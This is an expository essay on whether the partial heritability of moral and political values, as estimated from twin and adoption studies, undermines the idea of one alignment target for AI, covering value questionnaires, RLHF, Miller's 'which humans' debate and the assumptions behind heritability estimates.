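# The heritability of moral values and the idea of a single target for AI alignment

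## Moral values, alignment targets and the argument that links them

People differ in their moral and political values, and close relatives tend to differ less than strangers do. Behaviour geneticists, who study why members of a population differ, attribute part of this family resemblance to upbringing and part to genes. Researchers in AI alignment try to make artificial intelligence act as people want it to, and many describe the goal as agreement with "human values". Some writers argue that if people's values differ partly because their genes differ, no single set of values can represent everyone, and an AI that follows one set will not match the values of much of humanity.

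This diversity argument takes its premises from psychology, genetics and moral philosophy, and the meaning of "value" changes from one premise to the next. A geneticist who reports on "values" may have measured opinions about the death penalty, while an alignment researcher may mean the options that paid raters selected.

### Value, judgement, attitude and ideology

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are more general than attitudes or norms, which usually concern a particular action, object or situation. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends. Values can also conflict. Going to church may promote tradition, conformity and security but work against pleasure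 and independence. People's choices therefore depend on how they rank their values, and two people who both care about tradition and freedom can choose differently when the two conflict.

Views on abortion can illustrate the distinction. Suppose a woman holds tradition as a very important value and thinks people should respect the customs that their religion has handed down. When she hears that a neighbour has ended a pregnancy and thinks the neighbour did wrong, she is making a moral judgement, meaning a verdict on one act. She also wants the law to forbid abortion, which is a political attitude, meaning a position on a public question. She holds this attitude together with positions on marriage, schooling and crime, as parts of one picture of how society ought to be ordered. That picture is an ideology, in her case social conservatism.

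A person can easily hold one of these without the others. Her sister may share the judgement but oppose the ban, because she ranks independence above tradition. A friend may support the ban out of concern for the unborn and care little for tradition. Schwartz therefore warns against inferring people's values from a few of their opinions, since several values can underlie any one opinion. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* proposes a tighter link, tracing positions on public policy to just two basic values. Findings about the inheritance of attitudes apply to values only to the extent that the two are linked.

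### What the questionnaires measure

Much of the evidence comes from a few questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers often group care and fairness as "individualising" foundations, which centre on the treatment of individuals, and the other three as "binding" foundations, which centre on the group. Respondents first rate how relevant certain considerations are to their thinking about right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. They then agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". The developers meant this second part to capture judgements in context, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that its items are rather general, which would put them closer to values than to judgements as defined above.

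People do not always answer the 30 items consistently within a scale. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, which used a Polish version, reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of one scale, and its maximum is 1. The low values are unsurprising, because one respondent may read the care item "it can never be right to kill a human being" with abortion in mind and another with war in mind. The revised questionnaire, described in *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, has 36 items and splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit).

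The Schwartz Value Survey comes closest to measuring values in Schwartz's sense. Respondents rate how important 56 values, such as social justice, are as guiding principles in their lives, and researchers sort the answers into ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. People with little schooling struggle with such an abstract task. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents instead read short descriptions of other people, such as someone who finds it very important to be successful, and rate how similar they are to each person. *Beyond stone and timber* used a 21-item version of this questionnaire.

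The Wilson-Patterson conservatism scale measures attitudes using very short catch-phrases such as "Living together". According to Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg (2015), in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, its makers chose this format because they thought the questions in older scales were confusing and too easy to agree with regardless of content. Later researchers have kept the format and changed the topics. In *Disgust and the Politics of Sex*, participants answered "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain" on 16 items about current public policy.

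Two further scales measure something between an attitude and an ideology. Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is support for conformity, tradition and obedience to authority, and social dominance orientation (SDO) is a preference for hierarchy between groups. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation from Adolescence* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) measured both in 1,440 German twin families. One RWA item names obedience, discipline and virtue as the keys to the good life, and one SDO item is "If some groups kept to themselves, we would have fewer problems." The study had room for only four items per scale, and reliability was low, with alphas of 0.59 and 0.50. This much measurement error makes relatives look less alike than they are. Researchers with more time use longer forms, such as the 22-item RWA scale in *Neuroanatomical correlates of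 system-justifying ideologies*, which has separate statements for submission to authority, aggression and conventionalism.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has a different origin. Psychologists had long used dilemmas about killing one person to save several to study utilitarian thinking, roughly the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, objected that such dilemmas leave out the altruistic core of utilitarianism, its equal concern for everyone, near or far. Their scale therefore has two parts. Four items concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing, and five concern impartial beneficence, such as a duty to give up a leg to save a stranger's life. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reproduces the wording of the items.

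### What an alignment target is

An alignment target is whatever developers mean to align an AI system with, which may be instructions, preferences, values or a written set of principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the term more strictly, for a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training tries to increase. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes three steps for getting from the loose sense to the strict one. Developers start with an idea, such as helpfulness. They then write a specification detailed enough for the public to debate, and finally translate it into something a training process can use, such as ratings of sample answers. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, at first went straight from the idea "helpful and harmless" to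 ratings by crowd workers, and only later wrote a constitution, a list of principles, to serve as the specification.

Proposed targets for AI alignment vary a good deal. Gabriel (2020) compares six in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, moving from each to the next because of some fault in the earlier one.

- **Instructions.** King Midas got exactly what he asked for, which was not what he wanted.
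- **Intentions.** An AI that grasps what a person means avoids Midas's trouble, but people can intend foolish or wicked things.
- **Revealed preferences**, the ones people show in their behaviour. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and people often choose what harms them.
- **Informed preferences**, what a person would want if rational and well informed. Information does not cure malice.
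- **Interests.** Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong.
- **Values.** The AI does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society".

Gabriel words the first five in the first person singular: what I instruct, what I intend, what is in my interest. Only the last mentions society, after an "or", and that is where differing values become a problem.

Many proposals are written as though there were one set of "human values", partly because researchers have usually pictured one human. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that alignment work has tended to focus on the wishes of a single operator. The concerns of early writers also seem to have contributed. Gabriel quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really desire. Wiener's "we" contrasts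 people with machines, which makes the differences among people look small.

Training methods also favour a single target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to align language models, raters compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. If two raters disagree about abortion, their choices are still combined into one score for each answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the wider outlook "preferentist" because it takes preferences to be an adequate representation of human values.

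For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 alignment papers. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no specific group of humans whose values the AI should follow. They drew the sample from work published up to 2024 that cited four influential papers, mostly about learning from human feedback, so the figures describe that tradition better than the whole field. Some papers did name a group. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, wrote in 2022 that they had aligned it to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

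### Miller's question and the replies

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) argued that if people are not aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align any AI with "humans in general". He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and then on LessWrong, two websites where people debate AI risk. He wrote that alignment researchers seem to imagine either one user or all of humanity, while most real cases fall in between. His first example is a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Another is an AI that advises a platoon whose lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers have different careers and appetites for risk, and which operates among enemy soldiers and several thousand civilians. The argument rests on conflicts of interest, and the essay does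 not mention heritability. Miller made the genetic case separately, in a critique of shard theory, which holds that people acquire most of their values by learning.

One commenter answered that alignment is feasible despite disagreement, because the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as an AI saving someone who is dying of cancer. Miller replied that even this kind of agreement is rarer than it seems, since many people think ageing and death are natural and good, and might regard an AI that abolished them as evil. In the same thread, though, he granted that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, assault as worse than theft, and theft as worse than voluntary trade.

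Another commenter proposed a less demanding standard, under which an AI could obey the relevant human authority within the limits of international human rights law, and "alignment" would mean only that certain horrible results, human extinction above all, were ruled out. Someone objected that states enforce human rights law so weakly that an AI that followed it strictly would transform the world. Others pointed to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim AI at the wishes people would share if they knew more and had reflected longer.

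Safety researchers most often reply that Miller's question comes too early. Nobody yet knows how to give a very capable AI any chosen values and be confident that it will keep them, and these researchers consider that the harder problem. One commenter compared the debate to arguing over where a rocket should go before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Some also argue that aligning an AI with one person involves most of the difficulty of aligning it with many. Miller answered that people who are inventing rockets should certainly argue about where to send them, especially if many people would enjoy watching them land on their enemies. The researchers' reply concerns which problem to solve first, so the diversity argument could be sound even if that reply is entirely right. A developer who learned to align an AI with any values would still have to choose which ones.

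### The argument in premises

Writers seldom state the diversity argument in full. In the full version below, "single target" means one alignment target meant to serve all of humanity.

1. People differ in values that bear on what AI should do.
2. Part of the difference is genetic.
3. Differences with that origin would survive upbringing, information and reflection.
4. A single target must then override some people's values.

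Conclusion: no single target is aligned with humanity.

Surveys can test the first half of premise 1, though results may depend on whom researchers compare. Using data from 82 countries, Schwartz (2012), in *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, while the averages of most social groups fall in a similar order. Testing the second half, about what AI should do, requires studies in which people with opposed values judge the same AI behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues give a suitable case, in which a Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion. People who disagree about abortion law might want opposite answers. But the values the researchers drew out of participants were criteria for a good reply, such as helping her choose for herself or helping her find people with more life experience to talk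 to, and a chatbot could do both. So how much people disagree may depend on whether researchers ask about laws or about the chatbot's conduct.

The evidence for premise 2 is a heritability estimate, which is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it using data from twins, adoptees and DNA. Premise 2 is about the values in premise 1, so an estimate for RWA or for opinions on current policy supports it only if those measures track those values.

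Premise 3 needs its own evidence. Researchers would have to raise similar children in different ways, or give people who disagree the same facts and time to deliberate, then measure how much of the disagreement disappears and whether the rest is genetic. Adoption studies, long-running surveys and deliberation experiments each approximate some of this. No study can give people full information and unlimited time to reflect, so the premise must also rest partly on philosophical argument. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that instrumental rationality and full information are compatible with any end. If Hume was right, disagreement could survive reflection even if genes had nothing to do with it, so lasting disagreement would not by itself be evidence of a genetic cause.

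Premise 4 depends on the kind of target and the kind of decision. A chatbot can answer two people differently, whereas an AI that helps to draft an abortion law has to settle on one text. One way to test the premise is to list the decisions that AI will make for everyone at once and count those on which people's values conflict. Another is to ask people who lose such a decision whether they accept it. Klingefjord and colleagues had 500 Americans state and compare values on three divisive questions, including one on abortion, and 89% thought the final result fair even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. A survey can't settle, however, whether a person who endorses a fair procedure but dislikes its result has been overridden. Gabriel thinks the whole task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair, and researchers in pluralistic alignment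 try to design AI that represents or serves differing values instead of one averaged set.

The conclusion also depends on what "aligned with humanity" means. If it means agreement with each person's values, the conclusion follows from the four premises. But the commenter who wanted only to rule out horrible results could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

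## What heritability means and how it is estimated

Premise 2 of the diversity argument, that part of the difference in people's values is genetic, rests on estimates of heritability. Geneticists define heritability as a ratio of variances, where variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean:

h² = genetic variance ÷ total variance

The symbol h² stands for the ratio itself, not its square. Most studies estimate narrow-sense heritability, as defined in *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* (Kemper, Yengo and colleagues, 2021). It counts only additive effects, meaning the effects of DNA variants that add up one by one. Broad-sense heritability also counts effects that depend on particular combinations of variants.

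Heritability is the ratio of genetic variance to total variance, so it can change when either one changes. Suppose scores on a conservatism scale in one country have a variance of 100, of which 34 is associated with genetic differences, so heritability is .34. If schools and news media then become more uniform and the non-genetic variance falls by half, from 66 to 33, heritability rises to 34/67, or .51, although nobody's genes have changed. An estimate from American twins in the 1980s may therefore not hold in Sweden, or in America today.

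### What heritability leaves open

Heritability measures how far differences in a trait across a population go with genetic differences. A heritability of .34 does not mean that genes supplied a third of any particular woman's conservatism, because her genes and her surroundings worked together throughout her life. *Missing compared to what?* (Feldman and Ramachandran, 2018) compares trying to separate these causes to asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from each of its two sides. Across a large collection of rectangles, though, one can sensibly measure how far differences in area go with differences in width, and heritability is a measure of this kind.

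Genes can also be essential to a trait that has almost no heritability. Genes give people two hands, but the heritability of having two hands is close to zero, because nearly everyone has two and the few differences are mostly due to accident or illness. Any moral concern that all people shared because of their common evolution would also have a heritability close to zero. A low heritability for caring about one's children would therefore not be evidence that people learn to care.

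We also cannot tell from a heritability estimate whether a trait can change. Feldman and Ramachandran argue that heritabilities of 5% and 95% are equally uninformative about whether an intervention will work, because the same genes can have different results in a new environment. A trait can also be heritable without having its own biological mechanism. Divorce is heritable, but few people expect geneticists to find a biological process specific to it. Genes may affect temperament, health or income, any of which can strain a marriage. Finally, heritability within a population does not explain why two populations differ on average.

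### Comparing two kinds of twins

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and start life with the same DNA. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If genes contribute to differences in a trait, identical twins should be more alike in that trait than fraternal twins, and the size of the gap indicates how much genes contribute.

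To estimate heritability, researchers divide the variance in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. The first is heritability (h²). The second is the shared environment (c²), which covers influences that make people raised together more alike. The third is the non-shared environment (e²), which covers influences that make people raised together differ and, in most studies, measurement error. Geneticists call this the ACE model, for additive genes (A), common environment (C) and unique environment (E).

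The correlation between twins equals the share of the variance that they have in common. Identical twins have all of the genetic share in common and all of the shared environment. Fraternal twins have half of the genetic share in common and, again, all of the shared environment. With MZ (monozygotic) for identical and DZ (dizygotic) for fraternal twins, this gives two equations:

rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

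Subtracting the second from the first removes c² and leaves rMZ − rDZ = ½h². The rest follows by substitution, and e² is whatever keeps identical twins from being perfectly alike:

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

In an invented example, identical twins correlate at .62 on a political value and fraternal twins at .45. The gap is .17, and h² is twice that, or .34. Shared environment (c²) is .90 − .62, or .28, and non-shared environment is 1 − .62, or .38. If the two correlations were equal, h² would be zero, and c² would be zero if the fraternal correlation were .31, exactly half the identical one.

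Most current studies fit the model by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of h², c² and e² that make the observed data most probable. The logic is the same, and sampling error is still a weakness, because heritability is twice the difference between two correlations and any error in that difference is doubled. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of .34 would run from about .22 to .46.

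The formulas also depend on several assumptions, and for political values at least one of them is false.

### Partners who resemble each other

Fraternal twins share half of the relevant genetic differences only if their parents are genetically no more alike than strangers. But people tend to marry people who share their politics. Across many studies, partners' political values correlate at about .58, well above most personality traits. In *Not by Twins Alone*, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues (2010) found that American spouses correlated at .647 on an index of 28 attitudes and at .005 on extraversion.

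When partners resemble each other on a heritable trait, they tend to carry genetic variants that shift it in the same direction. This makes their children, including fraternal twins, more genetically similar for that trait. Identical twins already share the same DNA, so the gap in similarity between the two kinds of twins narrows. The simple formulas then underestimate the influence of genes and overestimate that of the shared environment.

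Correcting for this takes a little algebra. If partners correlate at r on the trait, the summed effects of their genes correlate at r × h². This raises the genetic correlation between fraternal twins from ½ to ½(1 + rh²). With r at .58, the fraternal equation becomes

rDZ = ½h²(1 + .58h²) + c²

Subtracting it from rMZ = h² + c² gives .17 = ½h²(1 − .58h²). The only solution of this quadratic below 1 is h² ≈ .47. Shared environment is then .62 − .47, or about .15, while e² stays at .38. The same twin data now give a heritability more than a third higher and a shared environment about half as large. Kemper and colleagues derive the general rule that the classic twin formula gives h²(1 − rh²) instead of h².

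How much we can trust the .47 depends on why partners are alike. The correction is right if people choose partners for the trait itself and have done so for many generations. But partners may also grow alike after they meet, or meet because they move in the same circles, and neither necessarily makes their genes more alike. Hatemi and colleagues favour choice as the explanation for political attitudes. They found that spouses did not become more similar over the years on most attitudes, and that the correlations persisted among people of the same religious denomination, income or education.

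Evidence from other traits is more mixed. Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, used genetic data on 51,664 British couples and found evidence of partner choice for 64 of 118 traits. For 40 of those 64, the couples were more alike than partner choice could explain. *Parental haplotype reconstruction in up to 440,209 UK and Estonian individuals* reports a correlation of .50 between partners' vitamin D levels with no sign of genetic matching, probably because couples share a diet and lifestyle. For education, however, there was more genetic matching than expected from the partners' schooling.

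The correction can also be too large. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* pooled 28 groups of twins and reported a correlation of .57 between the parents' education. Partner choice of that strength should have produced more apparent shared environment than the twins showed in total. If only half of the .58 correlation for political values came from partners choosing each other on the trait, h² in the example would be about .38 and c² about .24. If the .647 that Hatemi and colleagues found applied in full, h² would be about .50 and c² about .12. Both values of h² are above the uncorrected .34, but the range is wide.

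### Whether identical twins have more similar environments

The equal environments assumption is that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' *in ways that affect the trait*. Researchers in the field accept that identical twins more often share a bedroom and have the same friends, but this inflates heritability estimates for political views only if these shared experiences make people's politics more alike.

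If more similar treatment adds an amount d to the correlation between identical twins and nothing to the correlation between fraternal twins, then rMZ = h² + c² + d. Because the formula doubles the gap between the two correlations, it overestimates heritability by 2d and underestimates shared and non-shared environment by d each. With correlations of .62 and .45, a d of .05 would mean that the true values were .24 for heritability, .33 for shared environment and .43 for non-shared environment. For heritability to be zero, d would have to be .17, the whole gap between the correlations.

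Small violations matter more than they may seem to. A d of just .03, combined with a partner correlation of .58, would give a heritability of about .35, almost exactly cancelling the correction for partner choice. The two biases run in opposite directions, as defenders of twin studies often say, but this doesn't show which is larger.

Shultziner (2013), in *Genes and Politics*, goes beyond the usual objection that identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Shultziner argues that even the same surroundings affect identical twins more similarly, and that these surroundings wholly determine which traits the twins come to share. Identical sisters might both become devout in one town but both secular in another. If this is right, twin studies can neither prove nor refute a genetic basis for political traits. Verhulst and Hatemi (2013), in *Gene-Environment Interplay in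 Twin Models*, replied that Shultziner had misunderstood the field, in particular by thinking that twin researchers had overlooked such processes.

Part of this dispute is about the definition of heritability. If the sisters respond alike to a sermon because they have the same genes, geneticists count that similarity in h². But if they are alike because relatives treat identical twins alike, it should not be counted, and the estimate is wrong. Shultziner's point about content holds in both cases. It matters for premise 3 of the diversity argument because a genetic difference that makes people devout in one town and secular in another is unlikely to cause a disagreement that would persist whatever their upbringing.

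Researchers can test for the simpler bias. Littvay (2012), in *Do heritability estimates of political phenotypes suffer from an equal environment assumption*, had already done so with the Minnesota Twins Political Survey, which recorded whether twins had shared a bedroom, friends and classes and whether they had dressed alike. The equal environment assumption failed at the p < .05 level in 5% of the models, about what chance alone would produce, and the effects on heritability looked random in size and direction. Littvay concluded that critics should now specify how unequal environments are supposed to bias the estimates. The results are a good reply to critics who attribute the bias to shared experiences like these, but a weaker reply to Shultziner, because none of the four measures captures how twins respond to their surroundings.

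Other evidence favours the assumption. Some families are mistaken about which kind of twins they have, and on a range of traits the twins' true type, determined by blood test, predicts their similarity better than the family's belief does. Hatemi and colleagues also describe a study that followed twins from age 8 to 18. Identical and fraternal pairs were equally alike in their political attitudes throughout adolescence, and a difference appeared only after they had left home. If special treatment in childhood caused this difference, the effect must have taken years to appear. Contact in adulthood could still be a cause, if identical twins talk to each other more than fraternal twins do.

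Hatemi and colleagues compared fraternal twins with ordinary siblings, who are genetically just as similar. If special treatment of twins made their political attitudes more alike, fraternal twins should resemble each other more than ordinary siblings do. The researchers ran 56 tests, covering men and women separately, and found this effect in six, when chance would produce about three. They admit that the test is indirect, because it can detect an effect of being a twin but not one specific to identical twins, though they argue that an effect confined to identical twins is very unlikely. The firmest critics remain unconvinced. Joseph (2013) concluded that the equal-environments assumption had failed in political research and that scientists should reject genetic interpretations of twin data.

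### Genes that work through environments

Gene-environment correlation is a link between people's genes and the environments they receive, evoke or choose. Hatemi and colleagues give the example of liberal American parents who pass on their genes and also keep public radio on in the house, so their daughter receives a liberal environment along with liberal genes (a passive correlation). She may later choose to study at Berkeley (an active one). If she instead shows conservative leanings, her parents may send her to a Montessori school to counteract them. This correlation is evocative, because her traits provoked the response, and negative, because the environment works against her genes.

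These processes affect twin estimates differently. Both kinds of twins hear the same radio, and *How to estimate heritability* explains that parental influences like this count towards c² as long as both kinds experience them similarly. But identical twins tend to make more similar choices and provoke more similar reactions than fraternal twins do, so the effects of the resulting environments usually count towards h². When environments work against people's leanings, h² can be biased downwards instead.

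A heritability of .47 may therefore include much of the effect of the universities, friends and churches that people choose partly because of their genes. Counting this effect as genetic isn't exactly a mistake, since the resulting differences do correlate with genetic differences. But the estimate would be different in a society that offered people less choice.

Genes and environments can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Fredrickson (2009), in *ACE in the Hole*, gives the example of conservative parents who influence only those children who have a particular gene variant. Identical twins both have the variant or both lack it, so the parents influence both or neither, whereas they may influence only one of two fraternal twins. An interaction between genes and the shared environment therefore widens the gap in similarity between identical and fraternal twins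 and inflates h², even though the parents are as much a cause as the variant. If genes interact with the non-shared environment instead, the effect is counted in e².

### Non-additive effects and measurement error

The equations above treat genetic effects as additive. In some traits, however, one copy of a variant has nearly the same effect as two (dominance), or the effect of one gene depends on another (epistasis). Identical twins share all of these combinations of variants. Fraternal twins share far fewer, because each inherits a different random mix of their parents' DNA. They share only a quarter of the variance due to dominance, compared with half of the additive variance.

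If d² is the share of variance due to dominance, and there is no shared environment, rMZ = h² + d² and rDZ = ½h² + ¼d². The classic formula then gives h² + 1½d², which is more than the total genetic share, h² + d². The usual sign of dominance is an identical-twin correlation more than twice the fraternal one. In the example, the identical-twin correlation of .62 is well below .90, which is twice the fraternal one. Dominance could still be present, because shared environment raises the fraternal correlation and can hide dominance, and two correlations can't determine three unknown shares.

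Data from other relatives help show whether genetic effects are additive. If they are, parents and children should be about as alike as fraternal twins. Non-additive effects would make them much less alike. Hatemi and colleagues found that, across 28 attitudes, the correlations were similar for same-sex fraternal twins, ordinary siblings, and parents and children, at about half the correlation for identical twins. Non-additive effects, which are common in personality, seem to matter little for political attitudes.

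Measurement error, such as ticking the wrong box or answering a question about property tax more or less at random, makes twins' scores less similar. Both twin correlations shrink in proportion, so h² and c² shrink too and e² grows. If 85% of the variance in the example's scores were reliable and the rest were noise, dividing by .85 would give error-free correlations of about .73 and .53, and h², c² and e² would become .40, .33 and .27. The effect can be much larger with a very short scale. The four-item social dominance scale of Kandler, Instinske and Bell had a reliability of .50, at which a trait with a true heritability of .50 will appear to have one of .25.

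Hatemi and colleagues measured the noise with a second questionnaire, which nearly 4,000 of the twins completed about two years after the first. Using their model, they attributed about 14% of the variance in answers on school prayer to error, and 53% of the variance in men's answers on property tax. Two years is long enough for people to change their minds, so some of this "error" may be real change. All the twins who answered twice were over 50, and younger people's opinions may be less stable.

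### Adoptees, separated twins and whole families

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly. Unrelated children raised in one adoptive family share an environment but not their genes, so their correlation estimates c² without any doubling. Identical twins raised apart share genes but not a home, so their correlation estimates h². These designs could help researchers choose between the competing corrections for the invented political value. If the simple formulas are right, separated identical twins should correlate at about .34 and adoptive siblings at about .28. If partner choice has distorted the result, the figures should be nearer .47 and .15. If more similar environments have raised the identical twins' original correlation by .05, they should be nearer .24 and .33.

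These designs also have problems. Agencies may place children with families that resemble the birth parents, which again makes genetic and environmental influences hard to separate. Separated twins still shared a womb, and Feldman and Ramachandran point out that they have often grown up in two homes within the same extended family. When researchers assume that such homes have nothing in common, they count the effects of any similarities between them as heritability.

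Adoption studies can also show what passes from parents to children, which is a different question from the one twin studies address. *It Runs in the Family* examined whether adoptees in Sweden were more likely to run for political office if a parent had, and found that adoptive parents had a strong influence, for instance as role models. The study contrasts this with twin research on political participation, which finds almost no effect of shared environment. The two findings may be compatible, because few people have a parent who runs for office. Having one could affect a child greatly and still account for little of the variation in the whole population.

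Nuclear twin family designs add the twins' parents and siblings, and sometimes their spouses. Each added kind of relative provides a correlation that lets researchers estimate something they would otherwise have to assume. Data from parents show how alike partners are and whether children resemble their parents more than shared genes would predict. Data from siblings show which effects are specific to twins. *Familial Resemblance of Borderline Personality Disorder Features* describes how data from spouses help to explain why partners resemble each other. If people choose partners for the trait itself, a man's wife should resemble his twin more closely when the twin is identical than when the twin is fraternal. If couples match only because of social background, the kind of twin should make little difference.

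Hatemi and colleagues applied a design of this type to a survey of about 30,000 American twins and relatives. Allowing for special twin environments lowered the heritability estimates slightly, and allowing for partner choice raised them. The final estimates for most of the attitudes were between .3 and .7. Direct teaching by parents accounted for little of the variation. This is better evidence than comparing twins alone, but it replaces some assumptions with others. The model assumes that the pattern of inheritance is stable from one generation to the next and that the effects of genes don't change with age. If different genes matter at 25 and at 60, the attitudes of parents and grown children will be less alike than they would have been at the same age, and researchers may underestimate what parents taught.

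### When culture looks like heredity

Children inherit their parents' genes and also learn from their example. A Catholic couple who take their children to Mass may have devout children for either reason, and we can't tell which from the resemblance between parent and child. In 1973 Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modelled a trait that depended on both the child's genes and the parents' version of the trait. They showed that learning from parents could produce the family correlations that other researchers had taken as proof of high heritability.

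Feldman and Ramachandran use IQ as a cautionary example of how much heritability estimates can vary. A group of geneticists in Hawaii estimated the heritability of IQ at .75 in 1974. In 1982 the same group estimated it at .31, with cultural inheritance at .42, and did not cite the earlier figure. A second team, which allowed for cultural transmission and for the tendency of partners to resemble each other, had estimated it at .30 in 1978 and .32 in 1979. A third team later reported figures from .29 to .42, depending on its assumptions about partner choice and cultural transmission. Estimates from DNA are also usually lower than those from twins, and Feldman and Ramachandran ask why the twin figure should be the standard by which the others are judged too low.

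Feldman and Ramachandran also describe a model population in which the causes are known. A trait comes in two versions, and a child's chance of having the first version depends on one gene and on how many of the parents have that version. They gave the gene and the parents equal weight, made partners alike, and applied the usual twin formulas to the result. When the effects added up, the estimated environmental share was about three times the genetic one. They then changed the rules so that one copy of the gene had the same effect as two, and one parent with the first version had as much influence as two. With these rules, the estimated genetic share was almost twice the environmental one, although the two causes still had equal weight.

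This objection weakens some estimates more than others. If parents teach identical and fraternal twins equally, their teaching raises both twin correlations by the same amount, so it is counted in c² and not in h². In the model, too, the twin formula yields a heritability of zero when the parents' example is the only cause. Culture can be counted as heredity in a twin study mainly if it affects identical twins differently, for instance because friends treat them as a unit, and the equal environments assumption rules this out. The model is a bigger problem for comparing the influence of genes with that of parents, because the result changed about sixfold while the weights stayed the same. Fredrickson, who is also sceptical of the exact percentages, thinks even the most grudging critic must accept that genes have some effect on political behaviour, and suggests that researchers could settle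 for testing whether that effect exists.

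## Twin and adoption studies of political attitudes

Most of the evidence that genes affect political attitudes comes from studies of twins who grew up together, beginning in the 1980s. Separated twins and adoptees are much harder to find, but studies of them don't depend on the equal environments assumption. For some attitudes, adoption studies also give higher estimates of parents' influence than twin studies do.

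### Twins raised together

In 1986 Martin and colleagues reported on a large sample from the Australian Twin Registry, whose members had filled in a version of the Wilson-Patterson conservatism scale. According to Schwabe and colleagues, the identical twins' scores correlated at .60 among men and .64 among women. Since these twins had the same DNA and the same parents, non-shared environment and measurement error accounted for the remaining 40% of the variance among men and 36% among women.

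Eaves and colleagues later estimated the heritability of conservatism at .65 for men and .45 for women. Their data came from the same survey of about 30,000 American twins and relatives that Hatemi and colleagues used to estimate the heritability of 28 attitudes. Schwabe and colleagues used it too, so the American findings are less independent than the number of papers suggests. The large gap between men and women isn't unusual. *Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality* (1999) found that the causes of family resemblance depended on sex for almost every variable.

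A conservatism score also combines several kinds of attitude. Eaves and colleagues found that, based on people's answers, most of the 28 items fell into five clusters: sexual permissiveness, economics, militarism, religious fundamentalism and party preference. A devout socialist and an atheist who wants lower taxes could get the same total. We therefore can't infer much about any one cluster from the heritability of the total.

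In 2005, Alford, Funk and Hibbing urged political scientists to take this kind of evidence seriously. They compared identical and fraternal twins in a large American sample, with supporting data from Australia. Genes seemed to matter considerably for attitudes and overall ideology, but only modestly for party identification (the party people feel they belong to). Perhaps children often adopt their family's party, while their views on censorship or the death penalty depend more on temperament.

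The widest collection of twin data appeared in 2014, when another team led by Hatemi combined data on more than 12,000 twin pairs from nine studies. The studies spanned five democracies and four decades and used 19 measures of ideology. Schwabe and colleagues give the weighted averages as .40 for heritability, .18 for shared environment and .42 for non-shared environment. Hatemi's team found signs of genetic influence in every population and period, and on every kind of measure except a question that used the phrase "Left–Right". "Left" is a label, like a party name, and twins who agree about taxes and abortion may still disagree about what it means.

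### Twins raised apart

In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, twins raised in different homes completed the same 28-item scale. Bouchard and colleagues analyzed the results and estimated the heritability of conservatism at .56, according to Schwabe and colleagues.

That is well above the average heritability estimate of .40 from twins raised together. Partner choice could explain much of the gap, because it lowers the estimate in an ordinary twin study but has no effect on the correlation between separated identical twins. If partners choose each other for the trait and correlate at r, the classic formula gives h²(1 − rh²), where h² is the true heritability. A true heritability of .56 would therefore appear as .40 if r were about .51, which is plausible because partners' political values usually correlate at .58. The estimate for shared environment would then fall from .18 to about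 .02.

Partner choice can't be much stronger than that, though. If it accounted for the full .58, the correction would raise heritability to .63. Heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins, and the pooled averages imply that this correlation is only .40 + .18, which is coincidentally also .58.

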